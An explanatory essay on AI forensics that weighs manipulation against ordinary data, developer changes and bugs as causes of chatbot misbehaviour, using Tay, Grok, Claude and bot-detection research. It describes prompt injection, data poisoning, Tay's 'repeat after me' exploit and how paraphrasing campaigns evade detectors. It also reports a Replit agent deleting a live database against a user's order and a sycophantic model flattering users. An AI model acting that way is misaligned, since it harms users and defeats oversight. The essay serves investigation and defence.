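# Was a misbehaving AI model manipulated, or did it reflect its ordinary data?

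## The possible causes and how to weigh them

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with such a model. When a chatbot gives a false or harmful answer, the company that made the model, the business that deployed it, or a regulator has to find out why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call this work AI forensics, which means investigating an AI system after an incident and producing findings that can withstand a challenge in court or in a contractual dispute. Much of this work involves determining whether someone manipulated the model or whether the answer came from the ordinary text and instructions the model works with.

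In an invented example, residents of a small town called Harnley notice that a popular chatbot warns anyone who asks about moving there that a chemical spill in 2019 made the tap water unsafe. There was no spill. The town council suspects that a property company selling houses in the next valley manipulated the chatbot. But a local humour site once ran a story about a spill in Harnley, and the chatbot's operator had recently added an instruction to mention health hazards whenever a user asks about places to live. A town called Harnleigh, two hundred kilometres away, also had a real spill in 2019, so the search software may have confused the two names. Each of these could have caused the warning or contributed to it, and the warning would read the same in every case.

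### How text reaches a model

Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). No one can read that much text before using it. If a dataset consists of a list of web addresses, an attacker may also be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what the pages contain.

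Developers then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting it with smaller and more selective data. They first show it examples of good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, and the developers score them and make the higher-scoring kind more likely. Some of the scores come from the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in this way.

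The other routes open only when someone uses the finished model. Retrieval fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to read, so a new page can change the answers without any retraining. The model also reads the conversation itself, including the user's messages and pasted files. Finally, it reads the operator's instructions. Developers and the businesses that deploy a model usually put these in a system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message that sets out the model's role and rules.

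During use, a language model receives the operator's rule, the user's question and any retrieved page as one run of text, so a sentence hidden in the page can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this single channel. An investigator therefore cannot determine what a text did from how it arrived. A web page about Harnley might have supplied a false fact, or it might have carried a command to warn people off the town.

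### Four rival causes

Targeted manipulation is input that someone places in order to change what a model does. When several accounts, sites or people act together, it is called coordinated manipulation. In data poisoning, one form of targeted manipulation, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves as the attacker wants, sometimes only when a trigger appears, such as a particular word or phrase. The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues includes an adversary in the definition of data poisoning, so a joke that ends up in the training data by accident doesn't count, however much damage it does.

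The background corpus is the ordinary text that a model learned from or retrieves, and that nobody placed there to influence models. It includes jokes, mistakes and rumours. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list data poisoning, prompt injection, corrupted retrieval stores and several other attacks as possible root causes. They also include a null hypothesis, in which a model that is working correctly produces a harmful output without any attack, so that investigators don't have to start by assuming an adversary. This hypothesis deserves serious consideration for a place like Harnley, because a single joke can have a large influence where little reliable material exists (a data void).

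The developer's own instructions or training signals are a third possible cause. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main training signal that limited flattery. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI chose to train on these ratings, and nothing in its account suggests that users gave them in order to make the model flatter people. A developer's instructions can also cause misbehaviour more directly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok,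 after which Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Software faults are easy to overlook because the model and its data may be exactly as the developer intended. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints first looked like normal variation, but Anthropic later traced them to three bugs in its infrastructure.

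These causes can also act together, or follow one another so closely that they look like one. In the spring of 2026 users again reported that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three separate changes, the first two of which overlapped for some days. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On April 16, after reversing the first change and fixing the bug, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like one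 broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problem at first, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered.

Anthropic examined the system prompt by ablation, which means removing a suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Its engineers removed lines of the prompt to see what each contributed. In one evaluation, two versions of the model performed 3% worse with one of the instructions, and the company reverted it.

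Ablation gives the clearest results when there is a single cause. Suppose that the humour story and a set of planted pages would each be enough to make the chatbot warn people about Harnley. If an investigator removes only the story, or only the planted pages, the chatbot still gives the warning. Testing them one at a time would therefore wrongly rule out both. In other cases, two conditions are both necessary. Ezell and colleagues describe incidents as chains of causes and give the example of an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) that leaks private data after reading a malicious web page. The page and the failure to screen the agent's input were both causes, and removing either would have prevented the leak.

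How well an investigator can separate the causes depends on what they have access to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's maker has the training data and can link the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples by data attribution, which estimates how much particular examples contributed to an output. The firm that deployed the assistant has the logs and the retrieval store, and can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator sees only questions and answers, so it cannot tell a fault inside the model from a fault in its input. The maker has also updated the model by the time the regulator examines it.

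### Which input, and who put it there

Suppose retrieval logs in the Harnley investigation show that the chatbot read a particular page, and the warning disappears when the engineers block that page. The engineers then know which input caused the behaviour, but not whether anyone placed it there to influence the chatbot. People often treat these two questions as one.

Two otherwise similar cases differ mainly in intent. The BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* reports on a prank by Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran. In 2020 he published a story saying that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked it as an April Fools' prank the same afternoon, but five years later he found Google's AI tool presenting the claim as real. In the other case, the BBC technology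 journalist Thomas Germain wanted to see how easily he could plant a falsehood. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wrote an article on his personal website ranking himself first among technology journalists at competitive hot dog eating. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim.

Germain and Black each wrote a false page on purpose, and in both cases an AI system repeated the falsehood. Germain's page was targeted manipulation because he wrote it for AI systems. Black wrote his for his neighbours, so it was part of the background corpus. An engineer could block either page without learning which kind it was.

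The same limit applies to far more careful experiments. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents with AI agents offline, each in two versions that differ only in whether the reported cause is present. In one incident, from July 2025, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although the user had forbidden changes. The reported cause was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In the rebuilt incident, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with a shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with a temporary one.

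Across 108 such rebuilds, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, against at most 1% in the matched controls. This is good evidence of what caused the mistake, at least for current models in rebuilt surroundings, since the original logs were unavailable. It doesn't show whether anyone intended the mistake. In this case, the shared database was the result of ordinary carelessness, and nobody had attacked the agent. Wang and colleagues used the same design to rebuild real attacks, swapping the injected text for neutral text of equal length. In both kinds of case, a positive result is harm when the suspect item is present and little or none when it is absent.

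Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, planted triggers are indistinguishable from natural features. They worked with programs that classify images. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the training set and left the labels correct. The trained program then tended to classify other pictures containing a hat as cats. In another, they left the training data unaltered and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the program answer "tennis ball" because of how the original images happened to look. An attacker could exploit the hat and the ball equally well, although only the hat was planted.

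Khaddaj and colleagues then build a detector by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which each additional example changes the model most. They justify this by arguing that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger. The assumption is reasonable for cleaning a dataset but less helpful for determining whether there was an attacker, because the detector would also flag a strong natural feature.

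Evidence about intent has to come from outside the model, and most of it is provenance. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a document from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". For training and retrieval data, this is a record of where a piece came from, when someone collected it and how it changed. In the Harnley case, it would show who published the page, on what date, and whether the same people published others like it. Even a full record can leave the motive unclear, as it would if the page were the only one by an unknown author.

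An attempt at manipulation can also be real without having caused the behavior. The council might find twenty pages that the property company did commission to mislead chatbots. If the chatbot never retrieved them and no one used them for training, the warning still came from somewhere else.

### Weighing the evidence

Investigators seldom get proof of intent, so they have to judge how far an imperfect clue should move them. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. In the odds form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out for forensic science, with manipulation and an ordinary cause as the two possibilities, it reads:

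**odds of manipulation after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of manipulation before the evidence**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if someone manipulated the model, divided by the probability of seeing it if no one did. "Ordinary" here covers the other three causes combined.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 5% of incidents like the one in Harnley involve manipulation, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. The council finds the false claim on several websites in nearly the same words. Suppose this happens in 80% of manipulated cases and 40% of ordinary ones, because websites copy one another, as a larger news site did with the Cwmbran story. The likelihood ratio is 80/40 = 2, so the new odds are 2 to 19, and the probability of manipulation is 2/21, or about 9.5%.

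Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 incidents, 50 involve manipulation and 950 do not. The copied wording appears in 40 of the 50 and in 380 of the 950, so only 40 of the 420 incidents with that wording involve manipulation. Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that this case is 80% likely to involve manipulation because 80% of manipulation cases contain the copied wording.

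The starting probability of manipulation matters as much as the clue, and real data support more than one value. Wang and colleagues had 199 eligible incidents. Of the 72 that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, 88 involved an adversary, as one would expect of demonstrations. The incidents that caused harm in the wild give a prior of about 14%, which the council's clue would raise to about 24%. All 199 incidents together give a prior of 55%, which the clue would raise to 71%. The first prior is better for a real complaint, but it is still a loose fit for Harnley because these incidents involve agents that took harmful actions. The selection rules also excluded any incident that would need model training to reproduce, which leaves out most data poisoning.

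Now suppose the council finds that the pages all appeared in one week on new sites with no other content, a pattern that would turn up in 80% of manipulated cases and 4% of ordinary ones. That makes the pattern 20 times as likely under manipulation. From the same 5% start, the odds become 20 to 19 and the probability about 51%, so even a clue this strong only just makes manipulation more likely than not. Further clues multiply the odds again only if they are independent. Twenty pages with the same text and publication date may all come from one automatic copying service, in which case they are closer to one clue than to twenty.

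Evidence helps us choose between the causes only if it is more likely under some than under others. The fact that the warning is false and damages the town doesn't help, because we would expect it under all four. The table gives rough expectations for other findings in the Harnley case.

| Finding | Targeted manipulation | Background corpus | Developer's instructions or training | Software fault |
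|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning stops when engineers switch retrieval off | Likely, if the planted pages are on the web | Likely, if the joke is on the web | Unlikely | Likely, if the search software confuses the towns |
| The warning stops when they remove the health-hazard instruction | Possible | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| The logs show a page about Harnleigh and none about Harnley | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
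| The pages with the claim appeared in one week on new, otherwise empty sites | Likely | Unlikely | No bearing | No bearing |

Switching retrieval off is the quickest of these checks, but it does little to distinguish a planted page from the old joke. The sites' dates and owners are better evidence for that, and the council could look them up without access to the model.

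## Microsoft's Tay: a coordinated attack or toxic training data?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and shut down about 16 hours later because it was posting racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, while Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher, blamed the text the company had used to train the bot. People outside Microsoft had no access to the model, so they argued mostly from Tay's public tweets.

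### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team designed Tay to sound like a young American woman and to amuse people aged 18 to 24. The company said it had built the bot from "relevant public data" that it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" (The Verge, *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole*, 2016). *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) traces the technology to XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million registered users, mostly in China. Microsoft also said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, which helps explain why so many later assumed it had learned its insults from them.

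Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* puts the first tweet at 8:14 a.m. At about 2 p.m. Eastern time, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking outsiders. The thread drew 315 replies, and users shared screenshots of what they had got the bot to write. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He puts the start of the thread at 11:00 a.m., which matches 2 p.m. Eastern if he was using Pacific time, as he does elsewhere in the post.

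By Thomas's account, the board's users taunted Tay more or less at random for nearly six hours. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would post whatever someone typed after "repeat after me". Instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later. Tay signed off just past midnight Eastern time, about four hours after that if these times are also Pacific. It had sent more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute.

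Tay's account came back briefly on March 30 and sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest". Thomas speculated in a blog post that someone had hacked the account. Microsoft said it had switched the bot back on by mistake.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft first told the press that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected how people were talking to it. But on March 24 a spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He added that the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested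 the bot, but had made a critical oversight for this specific attack.

The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) and The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) both pointed out that Lee did not identify the vulnerability. He could have meant the repeat command or some way of changing what Tay learned. This matters because repeating a phrase affects only the conversation in which someone asks for it, whereas corrupted learning would also change what Tay told other users. Lee's statement also left out how many accounts took part and what share of the offensive tweets they caused.

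Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, doubted that there had been any coordination, since plenty of people will provoke a chatbot without anyone organising them. But the 4chan thread is good evidence of at least some coordination. Its members shared a target and, by the evening, a method, so those who followed the posted instructions were taking part in coordinated manipulation. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that other users joined in once they noticed what Tay could be made to say. Without a list of accounts, we can't know how much of the abuse came from the thread and how much from people copying what they saw on Twitter.

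### Merity's explanation

In *TayAndYou*, Merity (2016) argued that Tay was toxic before it had any contact with the public. He began with older programs that recombine other people's text, such as Mark V. Shaney, which posted to the Usenet discussion network in 1984 and chose each word according to how often it had followed the preceding ones. Google researchers later trained a neural network on film and television subtitles. When someone asked it what was immoral, it answered "the fact that you have a child". Journalists treated such answers as opinions, although the program was essentially generating film dialogue. Microsoft had published no details of Tay's design, but Merity thought it was probably a similar network that read the previous tweet or two and wrote a reply word by word.

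On this view, Tay's offensive language came from its background training corpus. Merity wrote that most of the replies that attracted attention for being clever or offensive were "almost exact repeats from the past". He thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning, meaning that its conversations never changed the model while it was running. He argued that Microsoft could at least have filtered out training text about Hitler. He called the training data "poisoned", but meant only that it was toxic.

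Merity did not deny that people had abused the bot. He listed two trivial ways to attack it: the repeat command and a game in which Tay captioned users' photographs. He also pointed out that in a day of 96,000 tweets, with little or no human checking, users were almost certain to find any insulting reply Tay could give. If, hypothetically, one reply in a thousand were offensive, Tay would have posted 96 offensive replies that day, more than enough to explain the news coverage without any attack or learning.

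His evidence for the copying is thin, however. He shows only one pair, a witty reply and a nearly identical tweet from a month earlier. He gives no count of such pairs and no match for any of the notorious replies. Neff and Nagy's account of the design makes his claim more plausible. They write that XiaoIce and Tay could store recorded conversations, search them and rank the possible answers. A program like that would routinely return old wording. A commenter on Thomas's blog who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages also called it "a search engine", though nobody confirmed the commenter's identity.

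### Echoes, copies and unprompted replies

Tay's best-documented offensive tweets are the ones it repeated on command. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer describes how this worked in *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016). A user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user typed something offensive, and Tay posted it back. The user could then share a screenshot of only the last message, which made it look spontaneous. Ottenheimer examined tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones, but he published only a small, non-random sample and no figures. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and attributed "many" of the nastiest to Tay copying users.

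BuzzFeed News found an exchange that comes close to a controlled test. A user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment. The same user then tried "repeat after me", and Tay repeated the words. The case for targeted manipulation is very strong for tweets like this one, because the user supplied the exact words they wanted Tay to post. Microsoft's design was also a necessary cause, since the trick needed a bot that would repeat anything.

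Thomas believed that a programmer had written the command by hand and that Microsoft should have caught it in testing. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he reported finding a similar rule in ALICE, a free chatbot library. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. ALICE repeated text that followed "repeat this", but it answered "repeat after me" with three dots. Rules of this general kind were therefore public, but Tay may not have used them.

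Tay's repetition of dictated phrases is poor evidence that it learned anything. Thomas at first wrote that these phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim in an update after searching for an example and finding none. The idea still circulates. According to PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users skewed Tay's dataset with the repeat command, and Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent people.

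Replies that match older tweets support Merity's explanation. A close match to a distinctive tweet from February is strong evidence that the wording was in circulation before the attack, and fairly strong evidence that Tay got it from the background corpus. But there is little public evidence of such matches among the offensive replies beyond Merity's own claim.

Nobody dictated the remaining replies, and nobody has matched them to an earlier text. In the best-known example, a user in an otherwise unremarkable conversation asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) uses this reply as evidence that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. Thomas read it as typical of a program trained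 on a large body of text, which had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then attached them to the wrong man. He suggested that asking whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced the same sentence with Jesus in it.

The reply fits both readings about equally well, though it does show that dictation cannot explain everything. Tay's contradictions are similarly ambiguous. Within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and also wrote that it loved feminism. We would expect this from a bot drawing on many people's tweets, whether they were written in previous years or that afternoon.

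### What a match to an old tweet can show

An investigator can search for a reply's wording in text from before the launch, and then in the messages that users sent to the bot. Anyone can try this with a search engine, and researchers have since automated it for very large training sets. Know Your Meme lists "Hitler did nothing wrong", which was already a catchphrase, among the themes in the messages that 4chan users sent to Tay. If Tay posted those words, an investigator would find them in old tweets whether the bot had learned them in training or from a troll an hour before, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A long, unusual sentence found in an old tweet but in none of the day's messages would be much more informative, but outsiders could not see the private messages or the conversations on Kik and GroupMe.

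Even a perfect match between Tay's reply and an old tweet wouldn't explain why Tay produced those words at that moment. If the bot ranked stored replies, the user's message helped determine which one it chose. Someone could keep asking loaded questions until an ugly old tweet came up. That would be targeted manipulation, even though the wording came from the background corpus, so Microsoft and Merity could both be right about the same tweet.

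The stored wording need not be offensive in itself. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied, "It was made up", which would be a harmless answer to a question about a film plot. Similarly, in the photograph game, users sent in a picture of Hitler and Tay added a caption about his "swagger", which was offensive only because of the picture.

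Merity's explanation doesn't fit the timing well. If the training data were the main cause, Tay should have produced some offensive replies from the first morning, including to people who weren't trying to provoke it. Thomas saw no sign of poisoning in the first few hours. But the trolls arrived later and asked nastier questions, so even an unchanging model would have looked worse by the evening. A fairer test would be an hourly count of offensive replies that excluded the echoes and accounted for users' questions, but neither Merity nor his opponents published one.

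Neff and Nagy write that functionally similar code worked well as XiaoIce on Chinese social networks but went wrong as Tay on Twitter, and BuzzFeed News notes that Microsoft's bots in China and Japan had caused no such trouble. This is weak evidence for an attack, because the language and presumably the training text differed as well as the users. Separating the effect of the users from that of the training data would require a bot with Tay's training data and XiaoIce's users, or the reverse.

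### The missing records

An investigator with Tay's training set could search it for every offensive reply and see which wordings Microsoft had put into the bot before launch. An update log would show whether the model or its store of replies changed during the 16 hours. If neither changed, Tay could not have passed the trolls' language on to strangers, and Merity would be right about online learning. If either did, engineers could ask the morning and evening versions the Gervais question many times, after the same conversation, and compare the answers.

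The third record lists what went into each reply: the user's message, the earlier conversation, any hand-written rule that applied and any stored text that Tay drew on. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond hoped for something similar, that Tay would return and explain the source of each of its tweets.

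Microsoft appears never to have released any of these records. It probably had at least some of them, since Trend Hunter's *Microsoft's 'Tay' AI Uses Conversations to Collect User Data* (2016) reported that the company could store users' messages for up to a year. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, and Thomas had to recover the Gervais exchange from Google's cache. Within days, the blogger Patrick Durusau asked whether anyone had a complete log.

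Thomas also quotes a developer whose own, much smaller chatbot started making racist remarks a day or two after its launch. The developer read the logs and traced the remarks about Asians to one vitriolic user.

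## Detecting coordinated accounts, and the test on Moltbook

Microsoft never published a list of the accounts behind what it called a coordinated attack on Tay. With such a list, outsiders could have used detection methods from social-media research. Researchers developed these methods mainly to find coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while hiding who they are or who runs them. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) lists faking grassroots support as one common aim of this behaviour.

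In early 2026, some AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, appeared to found a religion and declare humanity obsolete. Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to find out whether people had told them to.

### Scoring accounts one at a time

The simplest method scores each account on how closely it resembles a bot, an account run by software. Botometer, a service from Indiana University, computes a score between 0 and 1 from more than 1,000 features, including an account's profile, friends, posting times and language. According to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers most often count accounts above 0.5 as bots. The study also cites an AUC of 0.99 for the fourth version of Botometer, which means that a randomly chosen bot in the test data scores higher than a randomly chosen human 99% of the time.

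Even when a detector has a high AUC, the share of flagged accounts that are really bots depends on the starting probability that an account is a bot, as with manipulation in the Harnley example. Suppose 10,000 accounts join a conversation and 100 of them are bots. A detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people will flag 90 bots and 495 people, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are bots. If half of the 10,000 accounts were bots, the same detector would flag 4,500 bots and 250 people, and about 95% of its flags would be correct. Researchers who test a detector on a balanced sample can therefore greatly overestimate how many of its flags would be correct where bots are rare.

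Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020) checked Botometer against 4,134 accounts known to be bots or people. They collected Botometer's scores in English and German over three months and found them imprecise for estimating the number of bots, especially in a different language.

Even a perfect bot detector would have been little help with Tay, because the 4chan users who provoked it were people. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, found that coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high bot scores. But in two of the three cases they could check, most coordinated accounts had low scores, like those of ordinary people.

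### Linking accounts by what they share

Pacheco and colleagues look for groups instead of single accounts. They first guess how coordinated accounts might reveal themselves, then choose a trace to match, such as the same images, the same hashtags in the same order, or posts at nearly the same times. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) gives the reasoning for using links as a trace. Many people share a popular link, but they are unlikely to keep sharing the same links within a short time of each other unless they are coordinating.

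The researchers then record which accounts left which traces. They drop accounts with too little activity to judge and can give popular items less weight, since it isn't suspicious for many people to mention the same celebrity. Next they connect accounts according to how similar their traces are. One measure is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of items two accounts share divided by the number of different items they posted in total. If two accounts each post ten images and eight are the same, there are twelve different images in total, and the coefficient is 8/12, or 0.67. Finally, they discard the weaker connections and keep the groups that remain.

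In one case study, they collected 31,772 tweets with images about the Hong Kong protests. Twitter gave every uploaded image a new address, so they compared the images by colour, which also matched slightly cropped or brightened copies. They left out accounts that had tweeted fewer than five images and kept the strongest 1% of connections. This produced three main clusters, with 315 accounts in total. One cluster posted images in favour of the protests and the other two posted images against them.

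However, every dataset has a strongest 1% of connections, even if nobody in it is coordinating, so we also need to know how much similarity to expect by chance. Pacheco and colleagues left a formal test of this to later work, but they suggest shuffling the records of who posted what many times and counting how often a connection as strong as the real one appears.

The result would depend on what the shuffling preserves. Suppose two accounts each post in 20 of the 336 half-hours in a week. If they choose those half-hours at random, we would expect them to share 20 × 20 / 336, or about 1.2, so ten shared half-hours would look very suspicious. But suppose both accounts belong to football fans who post only during the 20 hours of televised matches that week. They then choose from only 40 half-hours, and the expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 40 = 10. A test that ignored the match schedule would flag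 the fans as coordinated even though they have never heard of each other.

### Activists, and the Hamilton 68 dispute

Activists often coordinate, and many do so openly. When Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that had posted identical sequences of hashtags on the same day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest group had 404 members. All of them had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent President Trump a message on a user's behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. These accounts were coordinated, but their users were campaigning for stricter gun laws. Share buttons on news websites also produce identical messages from people with no connection to each other. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting each group by hand, since their method does not establish intent or authenticity.

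Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a think-tank project, ran from August 2017 to December 2018. It showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance had linked to Russian influence efforts. Journalists and politicians often cited it as evidence that Russian bots were behind some American controversy.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains how its researchers chose the accounts. They started with people who openly supported Russia, people who spread disinformation in step with Russian state media, and accounts that seemed to use automation to boost others. They then found networks of thousands of accounts around these and picked the most relevant, based on how engaged each account was and how closely it resembled the starting group. The list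 included people who might not have known they belonged to a pro-Russian network. The Alliance estimated that the list was at least 98% accurate but kept it secret, partly because it didn't want to accuse even one person wrongly.

Twitter reconstructed the list from the dashboard's requests for data. The journalist Matt Taibbi published some of the company's internal findings in Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair*. Only 36 of the 644 accounts had registered in Russia, and Twitter staff wrote that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Most belonged to real people, largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Taibbi called the dashboard a scam that presented ordinary conservative conversations as Russian scheming. The Daily Dot, which had published three stories based on the dashboard, also reported the figure of 36.

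The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied in a fact sheet that it had never described all the accounts as Russian or as bots. It said it had chosen them for their engagement with Russian propaganda, so it was unsurprising that some belonged to genuine Americans. While the dashboard was running, the Alliance's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* had warned that many of the accounts were not in Russia, and that a hashtag on the dashboard did not necessarily owe its success to Russian influence. Taibbi answered in Racket News' *Hamilton 68* that the original site had described the listed accounts as either overt Russian media or "bots and trolls". The fact sheet also says that the team did not individually review or verify all the accounts, which is hard to reconcile with the methodology, which describes a manual review of the final list.

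The figure of 36 doesn't refute the Alliance's method, since the Alliance had not claimed that most of the accounts were in Russia. But the 98% doesn't support the headlines either, because the list included unwitting participants. The Alliance could count an account as correct even if its owner was an American who had reached similar views independently. The dashboard also tracked only the accounts on the list. To learn whether they pushed a hashtag unusually hard, one would have to compare them with several hundred equally political accounts that had no link to Russia.

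Some Russian activity was real. The Alliance points out that, in data Twitter later released, accounts tied to foreign operations had used #releasethememo more than 5,000 times. But the Alliance also thought such accounts probably made up a very small percentage of the hashtag's activity. The dashboard was therefore poor evidence for blaming Russia for any particular trend. Taibbi accuses the dashboard's makers of a deliberate scam, but the emails he quotes mainly show what Twitter's staff believed, not what the makers believed.

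### Accounts that never repeat themselves

Many coordination tests rely on accounts repeating the same text or links, but a language model can word every message differently. People also struggle to recognise AI-written text; *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites an accuracy of 50 to 52%, barely better than guessing.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this weakens the tests. They collected more than a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then added fake campaigns of 5 to 20 channels and had a language model write all the text for them. Each fake channel posted ten ordinary messages a day as cover and, in most versions, four that pushed the campaign's claim. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels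 a detector should find.

Searching for identical text worked perfectly when the channels copied one another. When each channel paraphrased the message, the AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Searching for simultaneous posts reached an AUC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, but about 0.5 when they spread their posts over six hours. Searching for shared links failed when the campaign left links out. An operator could make all three changes without losing anything.

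Comparing messages by meaning worked better. The researchers used a program that turns each message into a list of numbers and gives similar numbers to messages with similar meanings, even across English and Russian. This method found every campaign that posted its claim four times a day per channel. For the quietest and most varied campaign, with one such post a day and no distinctive names, the AUC was still 0.87. But on average only 3% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The others were ordinary channels that resembled each other more closely than the campaign's channels did.

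To catch 80% of that campaign, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the ordinary channels. With ten campaign channels and up to 195 ordinary ones, that means about eight correct flags and up to 32 false ones. The false flags fell mostly on channels that repeat the same sources. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain. An analyst who relied on this detector could still mistake people with similar views for a campaign, which is the error Twitter's staff saw in Hamilton 68.

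Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried the campaigns in a simulated Telegram where language models ran all the channels, and no detector could reliably find them. The ordinary channels reacted to the same news and used the same model, and their messages were about 40 times as similar to one another as in the real data. Moltbook's agents used various models and personalities, so the problem may be smaller there. But similar text would still be weak evidence of coordination on a site where language models were supposed to write everything.

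### Moltbook and the four-hour heartbeat

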